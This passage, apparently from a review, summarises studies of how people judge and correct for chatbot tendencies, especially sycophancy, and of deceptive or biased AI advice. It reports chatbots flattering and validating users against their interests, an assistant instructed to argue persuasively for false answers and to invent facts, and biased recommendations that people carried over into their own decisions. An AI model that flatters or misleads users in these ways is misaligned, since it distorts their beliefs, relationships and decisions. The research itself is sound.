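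Eighty people each wrote a prompt for a chatbot that would offer emotional support, and predicted its position on the eight scales. Their predictions correlated with the chatbots' scores (at 0.68 for empathy, for example). But they misjudged the level of 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse (none of the prompts produced a toxic score). They overestimated how empathetic, encouraging, honest and factual their chatbots would be, and underestimated how sycophantic and, above all, how serious they would be.

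The 11 errors are not independent. Participants gave one rating per scale, so someone who expected too much honesty could also appear to expect too little sycophancy. The ratings are also hard to compare with the researchers' scores. A participant who rates a chatbot 9 out of 10 for empathy probably means that it will be very kind, and can't know that the researchers set the top of their scale at the most extreme score they got from specially written prompts. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their coarse rating scale may have made people look less accurate than they are.

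Still, the optimism about honesty fits other evidence. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) found that people expected different responses to the same question from an AI and from a human, and hypothesises that they expect more objective information from the AI. The models, however, tended to assume that users wanted validation. People who expect objectivity from such a model are likely to underestimate how much it will flatter them.

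### Why the display changed so little

After making their predictions, 42 of the participants saw their chatbot's scores on a wheel-shaped chart, while the rest saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone then had ten minutes to chat and could rewrite their prompt. The chart made no detectable difference to the final chatbots, which had similar scores on every trait in both groups. Those who saw it wrote 1.64 different prompts on average, compared with 1.58 in the other group. Yet people rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness.

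Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy, that one session was too short and that people weren't pushed to think hard about the chart. Another likely reason is that people already had what they wanted. Both groups rated their success in creating the character they had in mind at about 6 out of 7, and a seriousness score gives people who are already satisfied no reason to start again. The chart also had no text explaining what a given level of a trait would mean for the user, or how much would be too much.

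Some participants had trouble acting on what they saw. One found it hard to make small adjustments because changing the prompt altered the whole character. Another explicitly asked for honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot did not prioritise honesty, and then received false information from the chatbot. Knowing how strong a tendency is doesn't help much if the only available control is too crude to adjust it by the right amount.

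These explanations are untested. Participants did not predict the traits again after seeing the chart, so it is unclear whether they learned nothing from it or learned something but did not use it. With about 40 people per group, the experiment would also often miss any effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations.

The display may have raised trust, which would have drawbacks as well as benefits if the display did not also improve people's designs. Participants who saw it ended with more trust in their chatbot than the other group (5.60 out of 7, against 5.13). But the increase in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups, so part of the gap may have been there from the start.

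### Showing scores during a conversation

A chatbot's behaviour can shift after the system prompt, as the user talks to it. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a follow-up with 246 people, therefore tested a display that updates after every message. The display shows six scales (empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness), charts how each has moved and flags the largest change.

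Each participant had two ten-minute chats, one with a helpful assistant and one with a bolder character willing to role-play. Before and after each chat, they rated the chatbot on the six scales. Nobody had a display in the first chat. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned each person to see no display, a fixed chart based on the system prompt, or the updating display.

To measure the error in a person's six ratings, the researchers squared the gaps between the ratings and the activation scores, averaged them and took the square root. Ratings and scores were both on a scale from −1 to 1. In the first chat, talking to the chatbot did not bring people's ratings closer to the scores. The error before talking was 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-player. After ten minutes of conversation, it was 0.64 and 0.69, measured against the average score over the whole chat.

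In the second chat, people with either display had a smaller error than people with none, by 0.36 standard deviations, so the average person with a display did better than about 64% of those without. People with the updating display had a smaller error than those with the fixed chart, by 0.32 standard deviations. Displays helped mainly in chats with the role-player. People with a display also matched the chatbot's final state better than people with none, but the updating display had no significant advantage over the fixed chart on this measure, where current scores might be expected to help most.

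Among people without a display, confidence in their ability to predict the chatbot also rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, while the other groups showed no such increase. A display may therefore limit overconfidence as well as reduce error. The experiment did not test whether the displays led anyone to act differently, for example by challenging a flattering answer or steering the chat away from romance.

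### Whether activation scores are the right standard

In the follow-up, the researchers graded people against the same scores that the display had shown them, so some of the improvement could come from reading the display rather than understanding the chatbot. Karny and colleagues reply that people had to judge the whole conversation, which no single score covered. That is true, but if the scores were inaccurate, people could combine several of them and still misjudge the chatbot.

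Some evidence suggests that the scores measure something real. In the follow-up, they rose steadily as the system prompt specified a higher level of a trait, and the prompted level explained at least 90% of the variation in scores for each of the six traits. In the earlier study, the figure was 56–57% for sycophancy and only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. *PERSONA* (2026) adds causal evidence from a related technique. When researchers shifted a model's activations along trait vectors, its scores on a personality questionnaire changed almost in proportion to the shift, except for a "dependable" vector, where they levelled off.

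But a score can rise when a model is asked to show a trait, yet fail to detect the trait when it arises in conversation. When the researchers simulated users, messages designed to elicit empathy raised the assistant's empathy score by 0.66, but those designed to elicit sycophancy raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. Either the messages failed to make the model sycophantic or the score failed to detect it. The simulation therefore gives little evidence that the display would alert a user to sycophancy.

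Whether a participant's rating counts as an error depends on the standard used to judge it. One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator, ignored the display, and gave the chatbot the maximum rating for empathy because its replies were "very kind and empathetic". The researchers counted this as a very large error because the chatbot's empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38.

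Karny and colleagues defend the scores by arguing that a model's disposition may not be visible in its text. A model might put pleasing the user ahead of accuracy without the reader being able to tell. This is a reasonable argument for sycophancy, where the user may not know what a franker answer would have contained. It is weaker for empathy, since if someone wants kind replies and gets them, it isn't obvious why an internal score should count for more than their own judgement.

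The obvious remedy is to measure behaviour separately from activation scores. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) records both for models that play economic games, along with another model's rating of the reply. The behaviour it measures is the actual choice, such as how much money the model shares. A similar test for users could ask them to predict how many of 100 mistaken claims a chatbot will endorse, then count how many it does. The study by He and colleagues already counted the tokens that GPT-4o bet or gave away, so the large errors it found don't depend on whether activation scores are valid.

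## When people prefer the behaviour they object to

Someone who notices a model's tendency and predicts it accurately may still choose not to correct it because she likes the result. A writer might keep a model's version of her text even though it changed her meaning, and some people want a chatbot to flatter them. In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues collected, one user linked ChatGPT's sycophantic replies to a preference for "significant affirmation". Others, by contrast, stopped chatting with ChatGPT except about practical tasks.

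The correction share is close to 0 both when people can't remove a tendency and when they don't want to, so finding out what they want requires separate experiments. The main ones so far are about sycophancy.

### Choosing between three chatbots

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of chatbots as personal advisers, with 3,075 participants in the United States. In the fifth, 500 people described a situation they wanted advice on and had a three-turn conversation about it with each of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4o. The sycophantic chatbot agreed with the user and supported their reasoning, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's views. Participants knew them only as models A, B and C.

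When the researchers asked participants which of the three chatbots they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. If all three had been equally popular, it would have got 33%. The other participants split fairly evenly between the neutral and the challenging chatbot.

People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best. They also found it easier to talk to than people who chose the challenging chatbot found theirs, but they were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was the most objective. Many participants therefore seem to have chosen the sycophantic chatbot for the conversation rather than the advice. The question may have encouraged this, since participants were asked which chatbot they wanted to keep talking to, not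 whose advice they would follow.

Two of the earlier studies suggest why the company mattered. In one, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want when discussing a problem. They wanted sympathy and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical advice about equally from both. In the other, 391 people talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated it higher for sympathy (by 0.54 standard deviations) and recognition (by 0.73) than the others rated the neutral one, with no clear difference for practical advice.

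People therefore liked getting from a chatbot what a different group of participants had said they mainly wanted from friends and family. But the researchers didn't report whether the 500 people who chose between chatbots objected to sycophancy, so some of them may not have minded it.

### A more accurate assistant that people liked less

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. The "soft-sycophantic" version was told to affirm the user before gently raising any concerns, and the "hard-sycophantic" version was told never to say the user was wrong. The baseline version had no such instructions.

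The researchers first tested the versions without human participants. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, each version gave an answer and then faced repeated challenges in favour of a different one. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time and the hard-sycophantic version 8.7%. On a general knowledge test without pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 54%, so the instructions had changed how easily the model gave in without changing how much it knew.

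Then 200 people each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. Another 198 each wrote two emails, got feedback from one version and revised their drafts.

| Version | Correct under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective | Discussions that changed an opinion | Gain in writing score (0–5 scale) |
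|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 36.1% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 37.7% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 35.7% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 38.9% | 0.24 |

On five-point scales, people rated the objective version clearly lower than every other version for respecting their viewpoint and for overall satisfaction. They also trusted it about half a point less than the baseline version.

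Naveed and Fain point out that this doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. Participants never saw the TruthfulQA answers, and the policy questions had no correct answer. Each person used only one version, so nobody chose between them. The objective version was told to be brief and to skip unnecessary praise, while the sycophantic versions were told to be warm. People may have disliked the objective version's manner rather than its independence, and a version that disagreed warmly might have done better.

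The versions did not differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails. Compared with the baseline, the objective version's effect on the final writing score was between −0.13 and +0.18 points, which rules out a large benefit. People who used it did somewhat more work, adding about 15 words to their drafts, against 7 with the soft-sycophantic version. A language model graded the emails. They were simple complaints about headphones and a noisy neighbour, and franker feedback might have helped more on a harder task.

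People lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the baseline, although the overall difference in confidence between versions was only borderline significant after correction for the number of tests. Losing confidence in an opinion can be useful, but few people enjoy it, and this may have contributed to the lower ratings.

### How much agreement people want

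People don't seem to want unlimited agreement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or give to a stranger. Participants talked to a standard chatbot before some decisions, and before others to one also instructed to help them feel confident in the way they were leaning. After each conversation, they said whether they wanted the same chatbot again, and the researchers acted on the answer for a random 1% of participants.

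Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points out of 5) and less enjoyable (by 0.03). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. These effects are tiny, but they suggest little demand for extra sycophancy.

However, the standard chatbot was already sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's initial leaning. Naveed and Fain's baseline was also sycophantic, and neither of their explicitly sycophantic versions got significantly better ratings. By contrast, Ibrahim and colleagues removed validating language from their neutral chatbot's replies in a second step. All three results would make sense if people prefer some agreement to none but are satisfied with the amount commercial models already provide. The tasks also differed, and people probably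 want more sympathy when discussing a troubled friendship than when discussing an investment.

Some of this preference may be sensible, since a person who prefers the reply that agrees with her may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of people's choices between model replies, the kind of data that developers use in training. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate.

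### Whether the preference is an informed choice

If people understand what a sycophantic chatbot does and still want it, they aren't failing to correct the tendency by leaving it alone. People sometimes call a sympathetic friend instead of a critical one, and they know why. The reasons participants gave for choosing the sycophantic chatbot fit this view, as do the writing results, where the more pleasant assistants had no measurable downside for people. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that a moderately sycophantic chatbot was better than no chatbot. On tasks with a correct answer, it reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

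The opposing view is that people choose without knowing what they are choosing, or at someone else's expense. People who mistake a chatbot's agreement for an impartial verdict, for example, don't know that they are choosing agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which participants described a sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" and free from bias. They mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to a chatbot that disagreed with them.

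This disagreement affects what developers should do. If the choice is informed, a developer can offer several personalities and let users pick. If it is uninformed, users need information first, and if it harms other people, informing the user won't be enough. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice of styles will protect users, because most of their participants chose sycophancy when they had alternatives.

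Three kinds of evidence could help settle the matter: what people choose once they understand the chatbot's behaviour and its drawbacks, whether they later regret the choice, and whether it harms anyone else.

### Choices after full information

Nobody told the 500 participants who tried three chatbots which one was sycophantic or how it might affect them. They knew how each conversation had felt but lacked other relevant information.

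Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner with a warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and others saw the same warning with a further line that this harms people's relationships and well-being. The two banners made people less inclined to use the chatbot again, but only by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. With an effect of 0.11, a randomly chosen person who saw the banner has about a 53% chance of being less inclined to return than a randomly chosen person who saw none.

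People may have understood the downside and accepted it, or they may have ignored the banner or assumed that it applied to others, a possibility the researchers raise themselves. Participants also had no second chatbot to switch to, and saying they would return didn't commit them to doing so.

A better test would combine the two designs. Participants would try all three chatbots, learn which was which and what the evidence says about each, and then choose one for actual use. A control group would choose without the information. With 500 people in each group, the share choosing the sycophantic chatbot would have to differ by about six percentage points between the groups to be distinguishable from chance.

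### Delayed costs and regret

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a choice by "reflective endorsement", meaning whether the person still supports how things went when she looks back with the preferences she has by then. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the answer depends on when one asks. Someone who never apologised to a friend might be content after a week and sorry after a year. Another difficulty is that the chatbot may have changed her preferences in the meantime, so she might endorse a result she would once have rejected.

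Ibrahim and colleagues' fourth study, which lasted three weeks, measured harms but not regret. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or to none, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. Many of the topics involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so that validation could do harm. People with the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They did not spend less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no different.

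A drop of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers planned the comparison only as exploratory. Some people might accept that drop in return for a dozen comforting conversations. But participants probably couldn't make that choice knowingly, because the effect appears only when one compares groups, and someone who enjoys her friends' company a little less has no obvious reason to blame a chatbot.

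*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of actual regret. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and elsewhere looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgement or take over her decisions. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got a thumbs-up more often than average.

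Ratings were well below average when users had evidently acted against their own values. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, and some wrote, "It wasn't me". However, the researchers often used regret as one of the signs to identify such cases, which partly explains the low ratings.

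Users who had come to believe something false gave above-average ratings, and most still held the belief. People can't regret a mistake they haven't discovered, so regret is good evidence that a choice was poorly informed, but a lack of regret is only weak evidence that it was well informed. It is weaker still here because Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation.

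### Harm to other people

Even a well-informed user can't consent to sycophancy on behalf of the person she has quarrelled with. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic one felt more in the right afterwards (by 1.04 points on a 7-point scale) and were less willing to apologise or repair the relationship (by 0.49 points). They also rated its replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments, involving 2,405 people in total, with results in the same direction.

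The live experiment compared a sycophantic chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified. Some of the difference may therefore come from the second chatbot making people feel guilty, and the experiment can't show how a sycophantic chatbot compares with a neutral one or with no chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral comparison in an additional study of 1,099 people. A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. But in the three-week study, the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice. The additional study did not test the effects of weeks of such advice.

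These experiments measured users' self-reported attitudes and intentions. To find out whether a third person is worse off, researchers would have to ask the friend or partner some weeks later whether the user ever apologised.

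## Correcting for a model's influence on one's own decisions

Someone who asks a model for advice but makes the decision herself can choose how much weight to give the advice. To remove a tendency's influence this way, she has to work out how much weight the advice deserves given the tendency. Probability theory gives an exact answer in simple cases, but even then a careful person can easily get it wrong.

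### How agreement can mislead a careful person

Suppose a shop owner thinks there is an even chance that moving to a new street would raise her profits. She asks a chatbot three questions about the move, and all three replies support it. An honest adviser would give a supportive reply with probability 0.8 if the move is a good idea and 0.4 if it is a bad one. By Bayes' rule, each reply changes the odds as follows:

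**new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the move is good / chance of this reply if it is bad)**

Each supportive reply from an honest adviser doubles the odds (0.8 / 0.4), so three of them raise her odds from 1:1 to 8:1. If the chatbot supports users 80% of the time whatever the facts, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.8 and her odds should stay at 1:1.

Now suppose a random half of the replies are automatic in this way and the rest are honest. If the move is bad, the chance of a supportive reply is the average of 0.4 and 0.8, which is 0.6. Each supportive reply multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.6, or four thirds, and three of them justify odds of about 2.4 to 1.

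| Share of replies that are automatic | Odds after three supportive replies | Probability that the move is good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| A quarter | 4.1 to 1 | 80% |
| Half | 2.4 to 1 | 70% |
| Three quarters | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| All | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The three replies could be identical in every row, so she can't tell how much to discount them just by reading them. She needs to know how often the chatbot agrees with people who are wrong.

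She should also give an objection more weight than a supportive reply. If half the replies are automatic, an objection has a probability of 0.2 when the move is good and 0.4 when it is bad, so it halves the odds that the move is good. A supportive reply raises those odds by only a third, so one objection outweighs two supportive replies.

Knowing how often a chatbot's support is automatic isn't quite enough to correct for it, because it also matters how the automatic replies are distributed. If the support is automatic throughout half of all conversations, rather than in a random half of replies, three supportive replies justify odds of only 1.8 to 1.

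Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a related case in which a chatbot picks examples that fit whatever the user believes. The user in their analysis reasons perfectly but assumes that the examples are a fair sample of the world. For example, 100 such people might have early evidence that makes a wrong explanation 70% likely and the right one 30% likely. If they state their guesses in those proportions, 70 tell the chatbot the wrong explanation and 30 the right one. After seeing enough examples that fit their guesses, the 70 are almost certain of the wrong explanation and the 30 of the right one. Each person has become more certain, but the group's average belief is still 70 to 30, so the group has learned nothing.

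The group's average stays the same only because people state guesses in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 stated the explanation they thought more likely, they would all end up almost certain of the wrong one. Neither outcome requires anyone to be stubborn or vain, and an open mind doesn't protect a user who is mistaken about how the chatbot chooses its examples.

### A number puzzle with a chatbot

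Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the new sequences for the second and third rounds.

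| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Show sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% | – |
| Show sequences that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Run the puzzle, with no instructions about which sequences to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants with the uninstructed chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, yet became slightly more confident. Someone who thinks the numbers must rise by two learns nothing from 8-10-12, but would see at once from an irregular set of even numbers that the guess is wrong. Confidence fell sharply among people who saw random sequences, which was mostly justified, since about 70% of them never found the rule.

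The difference between sequences that fit the guess and sequences that contradicted it (8.4% against 14.1%) could be due to chance. Of the people who saw random sequences, 16% dropped out without giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guess. Nobody told participants how the chatbot chose its sequences, so they had no particular reason to discount them. The experiment therefore shows how large the influence can be before anyone tries to correct it.

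### Sycophantic advice that still helps

In the puzzle, a chatbot that went along with people could withhold the evidence they needed. Real advice is usually more mixed. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study of 30 economic decisions, most of the considerations the standard chatbot raised favoured the user's initial leaning, but over a third did not.

That chatbot made people's choices less extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average choices of people who started out leaning in opposite directions, for example towards giving a stranger a lot or a little. Talking to the chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with deciding alone. By a lenient standard, the gap narrowed significantly in ten of the 30 tasks and widened significantly in one. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82.3% expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

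Conlon and Schwardmann think that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. Someone inclined to keep her money probably already knows the reasons for keeping it, so she may learn mostly reasons for giving, even if the chatbot mentions fewer of them. On tasks with a correct answer, people became more accurate as well as more confident, so their extra confidence had some basis, unlike in the number puzzle. Confidence also rose on questions of taste, but nobody can say whether the choices improved, because a less extreme choice isn't always better.

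The result doesn't mean that people saw through the sycophancy. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it moderated people's choices less, which wouldn't have happened if people had fully discounted the added one-sidedness. Still, even this version did not push people detectably further apart than having no chatbot, and it was much more sycophantic than the 54 commercial models tested for comparison.

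It matters a great deal to the shop owner whether the chatbot mentions the higher rent on the new street. She can take the rent into account even if the chatbot mentions it in a cheerful tone, but she can't weigh a drawback that she hasn't thought of and the chatbot hasn't mentioned.

### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

People could learn how far to trust a model if they found out which of its answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with psychology students. The students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with an assistant running on GPT-4.5 and could change their answers. The researchers had told the assistant to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible, and allowed it to make things up.

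In the third experiment, with 420 students, the assistant was right in all four of the first rounds for some students and wrong in all four for the others. In the fifth round, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of (95% confident, on average). Only some students learned the correct answer after each round. For comparison, some saw a one-line hint from the assistant instead of having a conversation with it.

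| | Gave up the right answer after four rounds of good advice | Gave up the right answer after four rounds of bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, 48% of students gave in to an assistant that had been wrong every time, and 38% gave in to one that had been right every time, a difference that could be chance. With feedback, the share who gave in to the unreliable assistant fell to 21%. That is a correction share of about 0.56 after four errors in four rounds, assuming nobody would have abandoned such a confident answer without advice.

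Feedback also had a drawback. Students who had seen the assistant get four answers right were much more likely to follow its first wrong answer than students who had received the same good advice without feedback. They had learned how reliable the assistant had been, but this did not help them recognise its mistake.

Some students seem to have had suspicions that they did not act on. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, students rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet on a final question they were unsure about, 89% of students with the always-wrong assistant ended up with its answer, as did 90% of those with the always-right one. Instructions at the start had reminded them that the assistant might be wrong and that they should think critically.

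Students did better when they knew something about the question. In the first two experiments, the first conversation was about an answer they felt sure of. The assistant persuaded them 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions they were least sure of, which are also the ones people are most likely to want advice on, it was about equally persuasive either way.

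These students faced a deliberately deceptive assistant, which is unusual. But four errors in a row, each revealed immediately, should be about the easiest pattern to learn. The recruiter from the earlier example gets much poorer feedback. She may find out how the people she hired turned out, but never how the rejected applicants would have done.

### Questioning the model and checking its answer

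A user without feedback can still cross-examine the model or look things up. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people question GPT-3.5 about difficult problems in law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each problem had two possible answers. The researchers said that the model was usually, but not always, right, and they chose the problems so that its own answer was right on exactly three out of four.

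People got 55% of the problems right before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying its answer every time.

People were a little more discerning in how confident they became. If a model is right 75% of the time, someone who learns nothing else from the conversation should multiply the odds of its answer by three (0.75 / 0.25). When the published figures are converted to odds, people multiplied them by about 4.5 on average when the model was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. So they could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but on average they still moved towards the wrong answer when the model gave one.

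In 72 cases, people reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work on a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another, and newer models may well contradict themselves less than GPT-3.5 did.

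Half of the participants had first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This made them no more accurate overall, but it did make them more accurate when the model was wrong, a comparison the researchers had not planned. Reading both arguments may have given them some of the contrary evidence that a one-sided adviser leaves out.

In a second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers, again 75% correct, to 48 similar problems and then spent about 20 minutes per problem researching online without AI. The research made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a group that earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Final accuracy was 73% among people who also received research questions written by GPT-4 and 74% among the rest, so neither group did better than if they had copied the model's answers.

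Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any of the model's claims. For example, an incorrect translation into Lojban can come with correct definitions of several words. Looking up those definitions feels like checking the translation, but if they are equally likely to be correct whether or not the translation is, confirming them shouldn't make anyone more confident in it.

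Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, while another two scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer may have lowered the best researchers' scores and raised the worst researchers' scores, but ten people are too few to draw firm conclusions from.

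### When the wording misleads

A model can also mislead someone with true information. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, use *rhetorical misalignment* to mean that the way a model presents information leads people to worse decisions than the information itself would justify. They recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience and gave them questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Participants chose an answer, read an analysis by one of eight models and could then change their answer.

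One question concerned a patient with earwax who had no other symptoms and could hear well. A participant first answered correctly for that reason, then switched to a wrong answer after reading in the analysis that the wax might be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion, the tendency to give possible losses more weight than equally large gains.

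People rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one (2.81% of decisions), and overall accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. On the whole, they used good advice far more often than they were misled by bad advice. People whose first answer was wrong found the correct one 36.4% of the time after reading a correct analysis. People whose first answer was right abandoned it 10.3% of the time when the model was wrong and 5.6% of the time when it was right.

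The human study doesn't establish how much of the harm came from wording, because each model wrote its own analysis and the facts varied along with the wording. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without advice, and some people would probably have changed a right answer anyway. Deference to the AI as an expert source was the most common pattern in participants' explanations (58.9% of those the researchers coded). Deference can be reasonable when the adviser is usually right, and GPT-5.1, for instance, was right on 86.7% of its questions. To separate wording from facts, the researchers also tested versions that gave the same information in different words, but they used simulated decision-makers instead of people.

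Only about one in ten participants here gave up a right answer when the model was wrong, compared with nearly half of Jones and colleagues' students who had a conversation without feedback. The questions and participants differed, but the one-line hints in Jones and colleagues' experiment also had a much smaller effect than the conversations. A persuasive assistant that can answer each doubt is probably harder to resist than a fixed text.

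### Errors that remain after the assistant has gone

An earlier study found that when advice is hard to discount, taking it away doesn't always remove its influence. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half of them, a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive, and for the other half the colours were reversed. Some participants also saw a supposed AI's recommendation above each picture. The recommendations were correct except on one type of sample, with a 40/60 split between the colours, where they were always wrong.

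In the second experiment, with 199 participants, people working alone misdiagnosed 6% of these samples, while those using the AI misdiagnosed 35%. Everyone then diagnosed another 25 samples without help. The people who had used the AI still misdiagnosed 18% of the 40/60 samples, compared with 5% in the other group, so a little under half of the AI's effect remained. In the third experiment, people misdiagnosed 37% of these samples with the AI and 33% afterwards, so nearly all of the effect remained.

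Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The second explanation better fits how people classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct diagnosis. Inattentive people should classify these more or less at random, but people who had used the AI tended to classify them in the direction of its error.

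In the third experiment, 80.7% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed the AI making mistakes. Even if everyone who noticed nothing copied the AI's error every time, those who did notice must still have made the error on about 22% of the 40/60 samples while using the AI, three times the rate of people who had not yet used it. They may have spotted an occasional mistake without working out which samples were affected. They also had no warning about the bias, whereas a later experiment added one to the same task.

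Practising alone first didn't help. One group in the third experiment began without the AI and got 7% of these samples wrong, but its error rate rose to 37% once the recommendations appeared. These people could check each recommendation themselves, but evidently they often didn't.

The unaided samples came immediately after the aided ones, so the study can't show whether the errors would persist until the next day. A doctor would also have years of experience and a stronger reason to look closely. But the results suggest that a recruiter who stops using a biased model might carry some of its preferences into the next shortlist she draws up alone.

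### Recruiters with a recommended shortlist

The largest set of real decisions comes from Jobindex, a Danish job portal whose recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, an AI system has recommended 100 candidates at the start of each search, and recruiters can use or skip these recommendations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

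Their measure of fairness is

**ratio = share of women in the database who are selected / share of men in the database who are selected**

At a ratio of 1, women and men are equally likely to be selected. At 0.70, a woman's chance is 70% of a man's.

| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, all vacancies | 0.70 |
| AI's top recommendations, where the recruiter used the list | 0.71 |
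| Contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Contacted through the recruiter's search, where she skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted through the recruiter's search after using the list | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted where the recruiter used the list | 0.85 |

When recruiters chose people from the AI's list, they raised the ratio from 0.71 to 0.79. If the neutral outcome is a ratio of 1, the correction share is about 0.28, so they left most of the imbalance in place. If the neutral outcome is the 0.81 that recruiters achieve by themselves, the share is about 0.79, so they removed most of the imbalance the AI had added.

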